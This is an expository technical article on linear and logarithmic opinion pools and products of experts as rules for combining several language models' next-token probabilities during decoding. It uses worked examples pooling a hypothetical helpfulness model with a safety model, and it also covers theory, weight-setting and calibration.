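# Logarithmic opinion pools and products of experts as foundations for decoding with several language models

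## Two ways to combine the next-token probabilities of several models

A logarithmic opinion pool merges several probability distributions over the same outcomes into one. It raises each distribution to a power, called its weight, multiplies the results and rescales the product to sum to one. Statisticians developed it for panels of human experts who disagree about the probability of an event. The product of experts, a closely related rule from machine learning, multiplies the distributions without first scaling the weights to sum to one. Both rules are now also used to combine the next-token predictions of several language models, so that models tuned for different aims, such as helpfulness and safety, can write one text together.

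A plain average and a logarithmic pool give the same result on many inputs. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, describe three climate experts who put the chance of a certain amount of warming at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The average is 0.5. An equally weighted logarithmic pool also gives 0.5, because the three figures are symmetric around one half. The two rules differ when one member is close to certain. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one forecaster gives an outcome a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.5. The average is about 0.25, while the logarithmic pool gives about 0.03.

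### How a language model generates text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It takes the text so far, meaning the user's prompt and whatever the model has already written, and computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. They can be negative and they have no fixed sum, so a further step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

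$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z(t)}}{\sum_s e^{z(s)}}$$

Here $z(t)$ is the logit of token $t$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the result is the next-token distribution. A worked example in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) has six candidate words with logits 0, −0.03, 0.21, 1.13, 1.305 and 0.525. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.086, 0.083, 0.106, 0.265, 0.316 and 0.145, so the most probable next word is "fox", at 0.316. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to all six logits would multiply the numerator and denominator by the same factor and leave every probability unchanged.

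The decoder, the part of the program that picks tokens, then either samples from this distribution or takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. It appends the token to the text, and the cycle repeats until the decoder picks a special end-of-text symbol. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the next-token probabilities of its tokens, including the end symbol.

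### Why combine models while decoding

A developer with several aims could train one model on all of them at once, but would have to fix the balance between the aims before training starts. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, point out that there are few objectives in use, often fewer than five, so tuning one model per objective is feasible. However, users might want any number of different balances, and the standard retraining methods need a new run for each. Mixing training data to reach a particular balance is laborious, and instructions in the prompt control it only loosely. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis–Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, give the same reason for combining models at decoding time: a new trade-off then requires changing only the weights given to the models,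 with no new training.

There are other motives for combining models. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) observes that many practitioners rely on finished models whose parameters they cannot easily change. *Dynamic Collaboration of Multi-Language Models based on Minimal Complete Semantic Units* (2025) proposes combining next-token distributions to draw on the knowledge in different models.

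The method requires keeping every model in memory and running each one at every token, though Shi and colleagues reduce this burden by storing the tuned models as small add-ons to a shared network. The models must also split text into the same tokens, or their probabilities refer to different things. Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by translating every model's predictions into bytes. Averaging the tuned models' parameters to produce a single model takes less memory and computation, but Shi and colleagues prove that, for most of the usual training penalties, the best model for a given balance is not guaranteed to be one of these averages.

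### The linear pool and the logarithmic pool

Suppose there are $K$ models, and let $p_i(t)$ be the probability that model $i$ gives to token $t$ after the text so far. Each model has a weight $w_i$, and the weights sum to one. The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean, with no weight below zero:

$$p_{\text{lin}}(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, p_i(t)$$

The linear pool, a weighted average of the models' next-token probabilities, sums to one without further adjustment. It is equivalent to choosing one model at random, with chances equal to the weights, and sampling the next token from it.

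The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric mean, rescaled:

$$p_{\text{log}}(t) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i(t)^{w_i}, \qquad Z = \sum_{s}\prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i(s)^{w_i}$$

The number $Z$ is the normaliser. With non-negative weights, it equals one when the models that carry weight all agree and falls below one when they differ, so it also measures their disagreement. Dietrich and List define the logarithmic pool only for distributions without zeros, because otherwise each outcome might get zero probability from some model, and the pooled values would all be zero and impossible to rescale. A softmax always meets this condition because an exponential is never exactly zero. The definition used in statistics also requires non-negative weights. Shi and colleagues allow negative weights as long as the total stays at one, which steers the text away from whatever a negatively weighted model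 was tuned for.

For language models the logarithmic pool has a convenient form. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

$$\log p_i(t) = z_i(t) - c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the logarithm of the sum in the softmax and is the same for every token. Raising $p_i(t)$ to the power $w_i$ and multiplying over the models therefore gives the exponential of $\sum_i w_i z_i(t)$, times a constant that does not depend on $t$. The constant cancels against the same constant in $Z$. What remains is

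$$p_{\text{log}}(t) = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i z_i\Big)(t)$$

A program can compute the logarithmic pool by taking a weighted sum of the models' logits and applying softmax once. The linear pool requires a separate softmax for each model before averaging. Shi and colleagues use the logit form in their main experiments, where they decode greedily. The token with the largest weighted sum of logits is also the most probable token in the pool, so they don't need to compute $Z$.

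### A worked example

Suppose two hypothetical models, one trained for helpfulness and one for safety, receive a request that might be harmful. For simplicity, the first token of the response can only be "Sure", "Sorry" or "However". The helpfulness model puts most of its probability on "Sure", and the safety model puts most of its probability on "Sorry". With each model weighted one half, the two rules give the following.

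| Token | Helpfulness model | Safety model | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.455 | 0.254 |
| "Sorry" | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.475 | 0.567 |
| "However" | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.070 | 0.179 |

The linear column contains simple averages. For the logarithmic column, a weight of one half means taking the square root of each product. "Sure" gets √(0.90 × 0.01) = 0.095, "Sorry" gets √(0.05 × 0.90) = 0.212 and "However" gets √(0.05 × 0.09) = 0.067. Dividing each by their sum, the normaliser 0.374, gives the last column. Averaging logits gives the same result. If we use the natural logarithms of the probabilities as logits, the averages are −2.355 for "Sure", −1.551 for "Sorry" and −2.702 for "However", and softmax turns these into 0.254, 0.567 and 0.179.

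The two rules differ most visibly on "Sure", the disputed token. Under the linear pool, "Sure" is almost as probable as "Sorry", because half of 0.90 is large whatever the safety model adds to it. A decoder that samples from the linear pool would open with "Sure" in nearly half of all runs. Under the logarithmic pool it would do so in about a quarter, since multiplying by 0.01 lowers a token's probability far more than averaging with 0.01 does. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) counts as a disadvantage of the linear pool that an outcome can keep a positive probability even when one member gives it none. The logarithmic pool still does not rule out "Sure" here, and leaves it about 25 times as probable as it would be under the safety model alone.

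In the last row of the table, neither model gives "However" as much as 0.10, yet its probability in the logarithmic pool is 0.179. A linear pool can never do this, because an average lies between the lowest and highest values. Geometric averaging lowers "Sure" so much that rescaling raises "However", which neither model favours but neither nearly excludes, above the probability either model gave it. Whether that is welcome depends on the token. A response that opens with "However" may turn out to be a careful partial answer or a muddle.

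The difference between the two rules also depends on the weights. If the helpfulness model has a weight of 0.8, "Sure" gets 0.722 from the linear pool and 0.716 from the logarithmic pool. If the safety model has the weight of 0.8 instead, "Sure" gets 0.188 from the linear pool and 0.040 from the logarithmic pool. The linear pool's probability changes linearly with the weight, but the logarithmic pool's does not, so a developer who adjusts the weights by feel should expect equal adjustments to have unequal effects in the logarithmic pool.

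### Pooling models that were tuned on rewards

The case for the logarithmic pool in language models rests partly on how developers tune them. In the usual procedure a reward function scores each response for one aim, say harmlessness, and training raises the expected reward while charging a penalty for departure from the reference model, the shared starting model from which all the tuned models descend. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the probability that the reference model gives to a whole response $y$, with the prompt held fixed, and $R_i(y)$ for the reward. The model that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty is then

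$$\pi_i(y) = \frac{1}{Z_i}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R_i(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z_i$ again only rescales. In words, tuning multiplies the reference model's probability for a response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If one response scores β higher than another, tuning multiplies its odds against the other by $e$, about 2.7. A small β therefore lets the rewards pull the model far from its starting point, and a large β keeps it close.

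Logarithmic pooling of such models adds their weighted rewards:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{K}\Big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R_i(y)/\beta}\Big)^{w_i} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i R_i(y)\Big)$$

The reference model has an exponent of one because the weights sum to one. After rescaling, the right-hand side is the model that training on the combined reward would produce. The linear pool has no corresponding identity because a sum of exponentials is not the exponential of a sum.

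As Kurennoy and colleagues state it, this strong result requires all the models to share one reference model and one β, and each model to have reached the optimum of its own training problem, which real training only approximates. The identity also concerns response-level pooling, which combines the probabilities of whole responses, while practical decoders use token-level pooling, which combines the models afresh at each next token. The two generally differ because models can assign similar probabilities to the next token but different probabilities to what follows it, and token-level pooling ignores that later difference. Adding rewards is therefore an approximation for token-level decoding.

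### Where the rules come from

Dietrich and List trace the linear pool to Stone's 1961 paper, or even back to Laplace. Stone considered a group that must decide jointly and agrees on the value of the possible results but not on their probabilities. In 1964, Madansky's RAND paper *Externally Bayesian Groups* introduced an axiom of group rationality, which requires the group's decisions to look to an outsider like those of a single person who reasons by Bayes' rule. The logarithmic pool appeared in 1972 in work by Bacharach, who credited it to Peter Hammond. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) takes the same attribution from Genest and Zidek's classic review, *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986). Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (1984) connected Madansky's axiom to Hammond's formula by proving that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic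 pool is the only rule that gives the same result whether a group pools before or after updating on shared evidence. Such theorems let one choose between formulas by deciding which requirements a formula should meet.

Machine learning researchers independently arrived at multiplying distributions. In 1999 Hinton proposed the product of experts, which gives every distribution an exponent of one, so the exponents no longer sum to one. Researchers later added and subtracted the logits of different language models during decoding to shift the behaviour of a single model, and in 2024 Shi and colleagues extended this to several objectives at once, with a weight for each. They derived a weighted product of next-token probabilities from the penalty used in training. Bacharach had written down the same formula for human opinions half a century earlier.

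## The logarithmic pool as averaged evidence and as the closest compromise

The two standard interpretations of the logarithmic pool are that it averages the members' evidence, measured in log-odds, and that it is the distribution closest to all the members at once under a particular measure of distance. The second interpretation also leads to an exact formula for how well the pool predicts, which bears on how to choose the weights.

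### The pool averages log-odds

The odds of token $a$ against token $b$ are the ratio of their probabilities. In the logarithmic pool the normaliser cancels from this ratio, which leaves

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{log}}(a)}{p_{\text{log}}(b)} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \log\frac{p_i(a)}{p_i(b)}$$

The pool's log-odds are therefore the weighted average of the members' log-odds. The hypothetical helpfulness model gives "Sure" 0.90 and "Sorry" 0.05, which are odds of 18 to 1. The safety model gives them 0.01 and 0.90, which are odds of 1 to 90. The natural logarithms of these odds are 2.890 and −4.500, and their average with equal weights is −0.805, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 2.24. The pool favours "Sorry" because the safety model's odds are further from even than the helpfulness model's.

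Log-odds measure evidence because of Bayes' rule. When someone learns a new fact, they multiply their odds for a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the fact if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so each independent fact adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, call this amount the Bayesian evidence and interpret the logarithmic pool as an average of the experts' evidence.

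For tuned language models, the natural starting point is the reference model. Suppose its odds of "Sure" to "Sorry" are 2 to 1. Helpfulness training multiplies those odds by 9 in one model, and safety training divides them by 180 in the other. The pool multiplies the reference odds by the geometric mean of 9 and 1/180, which is 0.224, and this again gives 0.447. The "evidence" in these factors is what training rewarded, so a very low probability from the safety model need not reflect any observation about the world.

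Averaging evidence is cautious. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that is ten times more likely to come up positive for those who have it. One positive result raises the probability of disease to about 1%. Suppose a second test of the same quality also comes up positive. If its errors are independent of the first test's, the evidence adds up and the probability rises to about 9%. If it repeats the first test's errors, the probability should stay at about 1%. Averaging the evidence gives about 1% in both cases.

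Roche (2019), in *Composite Bayesian inference*, makes the same point in terms of weights. Using weights that sum to one implicitly assumes that the members' information overlaps as much as possible, so predictions tend to be under-confident when the overlap is smaller. Setting every weight to one assumes independence and may produce over-confident predictions. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) notes that if the experts are independent given the true outcome, the result is the logarithmic formula with every weight set to one, which is the product of experts.

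Averaging evidence can still produce a more confident forecast than any member's. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, one expert gives three outcomes 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%, and another gives them 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. The logarithmic pool gives the third outcome 94.6%, while the linear pool gives it about 50%. The high figure is sensible if both experts are calibrated, so that, for example, outcomes they give 10% happen 10% of the time. Each expert has then found strong evidence against a different outcome, and neither has found such evidence against the third. "However" gained probability in the same way in the pool of the helpfulness and safety models, but nobody has shown that a tuned model's low probabilities are as reliable as a calibrated forecaster's.

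### The pool is the closest distribution to its members

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution $p$ to a distribution $q$ is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The divergence is the average, over tokens drawn from $p$, of the logarithm of the ratio of a token's probability under $p$ to its probability under the other distribution. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is also asymmetric, since with natural logarithms it is 3.88 from the helpfulness model to the safety model and 2.61 in the other direction.

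Now look for the distribution $p$ with the smallest weighted sum of divergences to the members. Because the weights sum to one,

$$\sum_i w_i D(p\,\|\,p_i) = \sum_t p(t)\Big[\log p(t) - \sum_i w_i \log p_i(t)\Big]$$

By the definition of the logarithmic pool, $\sum_i w_i \log p_i(t)$ equals $\log p_{\text{log}}(t) + \log Z$. Substituting this gives

$$\sum_i w_i D(p\,\|\,p_i) = D(p\,\|\,p_{\text{log}}) - \log Z$$

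Only the first term on the right depends on $p$, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when $p$ is the logarithmic pool. The pool is therefore the unique minimiser, and the remaining distance is $-\log Z$. In *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools*, Heskes derives the pool's formula by solving this minimisation problem.

Reversing the direction of the divergence gives the linear pool. A similar rearrangement shows that

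$$\sum_i w_i D(p_i\,\|\,p) = \sum_i w_i D(p_i\,\|\,p_{\text{lin}}) + D(p_{\text{lin}}\,\|\,p)$$

and the last term vanishes only when $p$ is the linear pool. In the running example with equal weights, the weighted divergence from the pool to the members is 0.983 for the logarithmic pool and 1.099 for the linear pool. From the members to the pool, it is 0.638 for the logarithmic pool and 0.522 for the linear pool. Each rule is thus the best compromise by its own measure.

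Minimising the divergence from the pool to the members steers the pool away from tokens that any member almost excludes, because this divergence is large when the pool gives such a token much probability. Minimising the divergence from the members to the pool makes the pool cover every member's most probable tokens, because this divergence is large when the pool gives one of them too little probability. Neyman and Roughgarden describe the logarithmic pool as the forecast that, if it were correct, would make the experts least wrong overall. The linear pool instead gives the probability of each outcome on the assumption that one expert, drawn at random according to the weights, is right. For a refusal decision, it is hard to see why a safety model should count only when a random draw picks it.

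### Disagreement and the pool's log loss

The log loss of a distribution on an outcome is minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave the outcome. A confident and correct prediction has a loss near zero, and a confident and wrong one has a very large loss. Taking logarithms of the pool's definition gives, for every token $t$,

$$-\log p_{\text{log}}(t) = \sum_i w_i\big(-\log p_i(t)\big) - (-\log Z)$$

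Whatever the next token is, the pool's loss equals the members' weighted average loss plus $\log Z$. The table shows this for the two models with equal weights.

| If the next token is | Helpfulness model's loss | Safety model's loss | Average loss | Linear pool's loss | Logarithmic pool's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.105 | 4.605 | 2.355 | 0.787 | 1.372 |
| "Sorry" | 2.996 | 0.105 | 1.551 | 0.744 | 0.567 |
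| "However" | 2.996 | 2.408 | 2.702 | 2.659 | 1.719 |

The logarithmic pool improves on the average by $-\log Z = -\log 0.374 = 0.983$ in every row, apart from rounding. The linear pool improves on the average by 1.568, 0.806 and 0.043.

Suppose that $q$ is the true distribution of the next token. Averaging the equation over tokens drawn from $q$, and subtracting the part of the loss that even a perfect forecaster would incur, gives the identity that Heskes proved:

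$$D(q\,\|\,p_{\text{log}}) = \sum_i w_i D(q\,\|\,p_i) - \sum_i w_i D(p_{\text{log}}\,\|\,p_i)$$

The last sum is the members' average distance from the pool, which equals $-\log Z$ by the earlier derivation. Heskes calls it the ambiguity. It measures how much the members disagree, and a program can compute it at every step without knowing the correct token. Because KL divergence is never negative, neither is the ambiguity, so the pool's expected log loss is never above the members' weighted average. The more the members disagree, the further the pool's expected loss falls below that average.

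Similar results already existed for squared error, where the error of an averaged prediction equals the average error minus the spread of the predictions. Heskes showed that this is a special case, because if each network's output is the mean of a bell curve of fixed width, averaging the outputs is the same as taking the logarithmic pool of the curves. *Bias/Variance Decompositions for Likelihood-Based Estimators* (Heskes, 1998) derives a related decomposition for any error measure that comes from a KL divergence or a log-likelihood. *Combining Predictors* proves that only one family of error functions has a natural decomposition of this kind whose spread term does not depend on the right answer.

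The guarantee compares the pool with the average member, and one member may do far better than the average. In the first row of the table, the helpfulness model has a loss of 0.105, while the pool's is 1.372. If the helpfulness model were exactly right about the next token, its divergence from the truth would be zero, the safety model's would be 3.88, and the pool's would be 3.88/2 − 0.983, or about 0.95. Adding the safety model would then have made the predictions worse. In the last row, however, the pool has a lower loss than either member. Large disagreement increases the gain over the average, but it often comes with a high average loss, so disagreement alone is a poor guide to whether pooling was worthwhile.

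Heskes notes that the linear pool's expected log loss also never exceeds the average, although the formula for its gain is more complicated. The logarithmic pool's guarantee requires non-negative weights. With two models and weights of 1.5 and −0.5, $Z$ is greater than one whenever the models differ, so the gain is negative. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the negative weights that Shi and colleagues use for steering.

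### Why log loss goes with the logarithmic pool

The constant gain in the table is an instance of a general link between scoring forecasts and pooling them. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score based on the reported distribution and the outcome. It is proper if forecasters maximise their expected score only by reporting what they believe. The logarithmic rule gives $\ln p(j)$ when outcome $j$ happens, which is minus the log loss. The quadratic rule gives $2p(j) - \sum_k p(k)^2$, which penalises the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome.

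Neyman and Roughgarden attach a pooling rule to each proper scoring rule. Let $G(p)$ be the expected payment of a forecaster who believes and reports $p$, and let $g(p)$ be its gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the payment varies with the outcome. The associated pool is the distribution $p^*$ for which

$$g(p^*) = \sum_i w_i\, g(p_i)$$

For the quadratic rule, $g$ is twice the list of probabilities, so averaging it produces the linear pool. For the logarithmic rule, $g$ is the list of log-probabilities plus a constant, so averaging it produces the logarithmic pool. In their paper, three equally trusted weather models put the chance of a direct hurricane hit on Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The linear pool is 35%, and the logarithmic pool is about 31%.

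They justify the pairing with an imagined contract. A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject will be paid under some proper scoring rule. She hires experts and promises each one the same kind of payment, multiplied by the expert's weight. Her profit is her own payment minus what she pays them. Reporting the associated pool gives her the same profit whatever happens, and no other report guarantees as much in the worst case. Under the logarithmic rule, another report could match the pool's profit on every outcome only by giving every outcome at least as much probability, and since both reports sum to one, they would have to be identical. In the table, the worst-case gain is 0.983 for the logarithmic pool and 0.043 for the linear pool.

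Choosing a scoring rule means judging how much different errors matter. Neyman and Roughgarden point out that the logarithmic rule treats probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 as quite different, while the quadratic rule treats them as nearly the same. If a token opens a harmful answer, the difference between one response in a hundred and one in a thousand may matter a great deal when a system answers millions of requests. This is a reason to prefer the logarithmic pool for such tokens, provided that the safety model's small probabilities are accurate enough to distinguish between such rates.

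### Setting the weights without outcomes

Everything so far takes the weights as given. The criterion that defines the pool, the smallest weighted divergence to the members, does not work for choosing them, because putting all the weight on any single member makes the weighted divergence zero. *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling* (Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2023) compares criteria that avoid this problem.

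One criterion for choosing the weights is maximum entropy, which makes the pooled distribution as spread out as possible. Its supporters argue that such a pool adds the least unwarranted certainty, but the solution may not be unique. Another is minimum divergence, which minimises the unweighted sum of divergences from the members to the pool and always gives a single pooled distribution. Neither criterion requires observed outcomes.

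Carvalho and colleagues apply these criteria to an older example in which four experts estimate the probability that a unit survives. A third, Bayesian method also uses the results of a later test, which recorded nine survivals in ten trials. The table gives the weights, with the experts' average estimates in the headings.

| Method | Expert A (0.95) | Expert B (0.80) | Expert C (0.90) | Expert D (0.70) |
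|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy, before the test | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Minimum divergence, before the test | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Bayesian, after the test | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

Maximum entropy gives all the weight to the vaguest expert, whose estimate was also the furthest from the test result. Minimum divergence discards two experts, including the one whose estimate matched the result exactly.

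Maximum entropy would give the helpfulness model a weight of about 0.6 when it is pooled with the safety model. At that weight, "Sure" has a probability of 0.40 and "Sorry" 0.43, so the pool is almost equally likely to comply or refuse. The criterion is a poor way to decide how a model should respond to a risky request, though it may suit an analyst who has no idea which expert to trust.

### Learning the weights from outcomes

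The Bayesian method puts a probability distribution on the weights and updates it as data arrive. Carvalho and colleagues show that this can protect against a misleading member of the pool. They pooled a vague prior for how fast influenza spreads with an informative one based on earlier studies, then updated on data from a 1978 outbreak in which 512 of 763 boys at an English boarding school fell ill. The outbreak was unusually fast, and the average weight on the vague prior rose from 0.5 to 0.77, though plausible weights still ranged from 0.21 to 0.99. In a simulated example with three experts, the weights remained considerably uncertain even after 10,000 observations.

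Other methods look for a single best set of weights. Heskes approximates the ambiguity by half the weighted average of the divergences between pairs of members, which turns the search into a quadratic programming problem that standard software can solve. The approximation assumes that the members are close together. For the helpfulness and safety models, it gives 0.81 instead of 0.98. The solution tends to give many members a weight of zero, so Heskes suggests averaging the solutions from about 20 slightly different estimates of the divergences. Roche minimises the log loss on training examples directly and lets the weights have any non-negative sum. This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. In a breast-cancer data set, Roche found no clear relation between a feature's learned weight and how well it separated the two classes by itself, because the weights also depend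 on the overlap between features. *Diversity in logarithmic opinion pools* (2007) used weighted pools to reduce overfitting in models that label names in text, and studied how the pools depend on differences among their members.

Online learning adjusts the weights after every prediction. It is usually judged by regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed weights in hindsight. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that when the pool matches the scoring rule, the score is a concave function of the weights, so small steps in the direction of improvement work well. For bounded scores, regret after $T$ predictions grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so the average regret per prediction shrinks towards zero. The best fixed weights do at least as well as the best single member, which makes them a demanding benchmark.

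*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* shows that, because log loss has no upper bound, an adversary who controls both the forecasts and the outcomes can keep the learner's average regret from shrinking as the number of rounds $T$ grows. Suppose that in the first round, the expert with at least half the weight gives the true outcome a probability of $e^{-T}$, and the other expert gives it one half. The pool's loss is then at least about $T/2$. If the second expert predicts perfectly from then on, the learner can never make up the difference.

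The paper addresses this by assuming that the experts are calibrated. An adversary may still choose how the forecasts relate to one another, but an outcome to which an expert gives a probability of $e^{-T}$ happens only that often. Disastrous losses are then rare enough for an algorithm to keep its expected regret within a constant times $\sqrt{T}\log T$. Approximate calibration is enough, as long as no expert understates the probability of any outcome by more than a constant factor. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of possible outcomes, so it is weak for a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. The algorithm must choose its weights before it sees the forecasts, because otherwise it could pick weights that reproduce the linear pool or almost any other rule. This freedom also matters when weights vary with the context.

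The paper cites evidence that modern neural networks, including language models, are often well calibrated when their training minimises log loss. But if a reference model's probabilities match the frequencies of tokens in ordinary text, a model trained on a reward, which multiplies those probabilities by a reward factor, will in general no longer match them. A safety model may give "Sure" a probability of 0.0001 because its training penalised compliance, even if people often answer such requests with "Sure". The calibration assumption, which keeps log loss manageable, is thus least secure for the kind of model that a developer would want to combine.

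### When the weights express a preference

All the methods that learn from outcomes need something to score the pool against. For a hurricane forecast this is the observed weather, and for ordinary language modelling it is the next token of a real text. A user who gives the safety model a weight of 0.8 is expressing how much they care about safety, not claiming that the model's probabilities are more accurate, so no later event can show that the weight was wrong.

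A developer could create a standard by collecting responses that people judged to be good. The learning methods could then find the weights under which the pool gives those responses the highest probability. These weights would reflect the judges' trade-off between helpfulness and safety, so a user with a different trade-off would need a different collection. Maximum entropy and minimum divergence need no collection, but they depend only on the models' distributions, so they would give every user the same weights.

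## Products of experts and how they differ from logarithmic pools

A logarithmic pool divides a total weight of one among its members, so a larger weight for one model means a smaller weight for the others. A product of experts gives every model an exponent of one:

$$p_{\text{prod}}(t) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i(t), \qquad Z = \sum_s \prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i(s)$$

In a product of experts, the exponents add up to the number of models, and each added model can make the combined distribution more concentrated. This extra concentration is less justified the more the models have in common, and models tuned from one reference model share a great deal.

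### Each expert enforces one constraint

In *Products of Experts*, Hinton proposed the rule for data that must satisfy many constraints at once. Each expert is a fairly simple probability model that gives high probability to whatever meets one constraint. It can ignore the other constraints because other experts give low probability to anything that breaks them. For sentences, he suggested one expert for consistent tenses and another for subject-verb agreement in number.

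Suppose a sentence begins "Yesterday they" and the next word is one of "were", "was", "are" or "is". The table shows two hypothetical experts of this kind, with equal weights in both pools.

| Next word | Tense expert | Number expert | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "were" | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| "was" | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| "are" | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
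| "is" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Each expert gives the correct word, "were", the same probability as one wrong word, but the product gives "were" 0.81. The linear pool leaves it at 0.45 and gives half the probability to words that break exactly one rule. The logarithmic pool gives "were" a higher probability than either expert does, but a lower one than the product does.

Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, explains why a mixture, his term for the linear pool, does badly when data vary in many ways. Describing the shape, pose, expression and lighting of a face takes about 35 numbers, and a person who sees the face in good light can judge all of them precisely. Each model in a mixture must be broad to cover the whole range of faces, and the mixture cannot be sharper than its members. The product of two bell curves of equal width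 is narrower than either by a factor of √2, whereas their equally weighted logarithmic pool has the same width as each, and their mixture is at least as wide.

Hinton also describes a way to sample from a product by drawing one outcome from each expert independently and repeating until all the outcomes match. In the running example, the helpfulness and safety models would produce the same token in about 6% of rounds, and in 77% of those rounds the token would be "Sorry". A decoder doesn't need this slow procedure because it can compute $Z$ by summing one number for each token in the vocabulary. Computing $Z$ for whole responses would require summing over every possible text, the same obstacle Hinton faced with images.

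A product of experts can be less sharp than its members. The product of the helpfulness and safety models gives 0.154 to "Sure", 0.769 to "Sorry" and 0.077 to "However", whereas each model alone gives 0.90 to its most probable token. Sharpening requires some outcome to which all the experts assign reasonably high probability, and these two models put most of their probability on opposite answers.

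### Experts trained together and models trained apart

Hinton trained his experts jointly. His learning rule raises the probability each expert gives to real examples and lowers the probability it gives to examples the whole product currently generates. An expert may therefore give high probability to many wrong outcomes, as long as some other expert gives them low probability. Sampling from the product at every training step would be too slow, so Hinton used slightly altered copies of the real examples instead, a shortcut he named contrastive divergence.

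In one demonstration he fitted 15 experts to points in tight clusters on a grid. After fitting, two experts' elongated bell curves crossed at each cluster. Five of the experts were unnecessary and stayed vague, so they barely affected the product. The fitted product also generated points at a grid position where the training data had none, because the constraints the experts had learned allowed that combination.

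The models that a developer combines at decoding time have not been trained together, as the experts in a product of experts are. A safety model, for example, is a complete language model, with probabilities that reflect grammar, facts and style as well as safety. Nobody trained it to give a flat distribution when a token has no bearing on safety, or to complement the helpfulness model. In his first paper on products of experts, Hinton pointed out that research on logarithmic pools had concentrated on finding weights for experts that had learned separately, whereas he wanted to train the experts cooperatively.

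Hinton did consider training experts separately as a way to initialise a product. He wrote that each expert's distribution must then be raised to a fractional power before multiplying, which gives something like a logarithmic pool. In his first paper he called this an efficient way to start, but by 2002 his simulations had shown that separately trained experts were far more likely to get stuck in poor solutions than experts that started out random and vague. His results are therefore evidence for using exponents of one when experts are trained together, but they give little support for multiplying separately trained language models with exponents of one.

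### Exponents that sum to more than one

Suppose the exponents $a_i$ are positive and sum to $s$. The weighted product is then a logarithmic pool with weights $a_i/s$, raised to the power $s$ and rescaled:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i(t)^{a_i} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i(t)^{a_i/s}\Big)^{s}$$

For a language model, this is the same as multiplying the pool's logits by $s$ before the softmax. With two models and exponents of one, $s$ is 2. In the running example, the logarithmic pool is 0.254, 0.567 and 0.179. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one gives 0.154, 0.769 and 0.077. The odds of "Sorry" to "Sure" rise from 2.24 to 5 because the product adds the models' log-odds, while the pool averages them.

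Multiplying the helpfulness model by an identical copy of itself gives "Sure" a probability of 0.994 and the other two tokens 0.003 each. The copy adds no new information, yet the chance of any other opening falls from 10% to 0.6%. With three copies, "Sure" would rise to 0.9997. A logarithmic pool would leave it at 0.90 however many copies it contained, a property called unanimity.

*Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (Razo and Cohen, 2026) observes that scaling all the exponents by the same positive factor never changes the order of the outcomes. A greedy decoder would therefore write the same text with the product as with the equally weighted logarithmic pool. The factor affects sampling, however, and can change which of two groups of outcomes is more probable. Suppose a logarithmic pool gives 0.40 to one token that opens a refusal and 0.20 to each of three tokens that open an answer. An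 answer is then more likely than a refusal (0.60 to 0.40). Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the refusal 0.57 and the three answers a total of 0.43, although the models have not changed.

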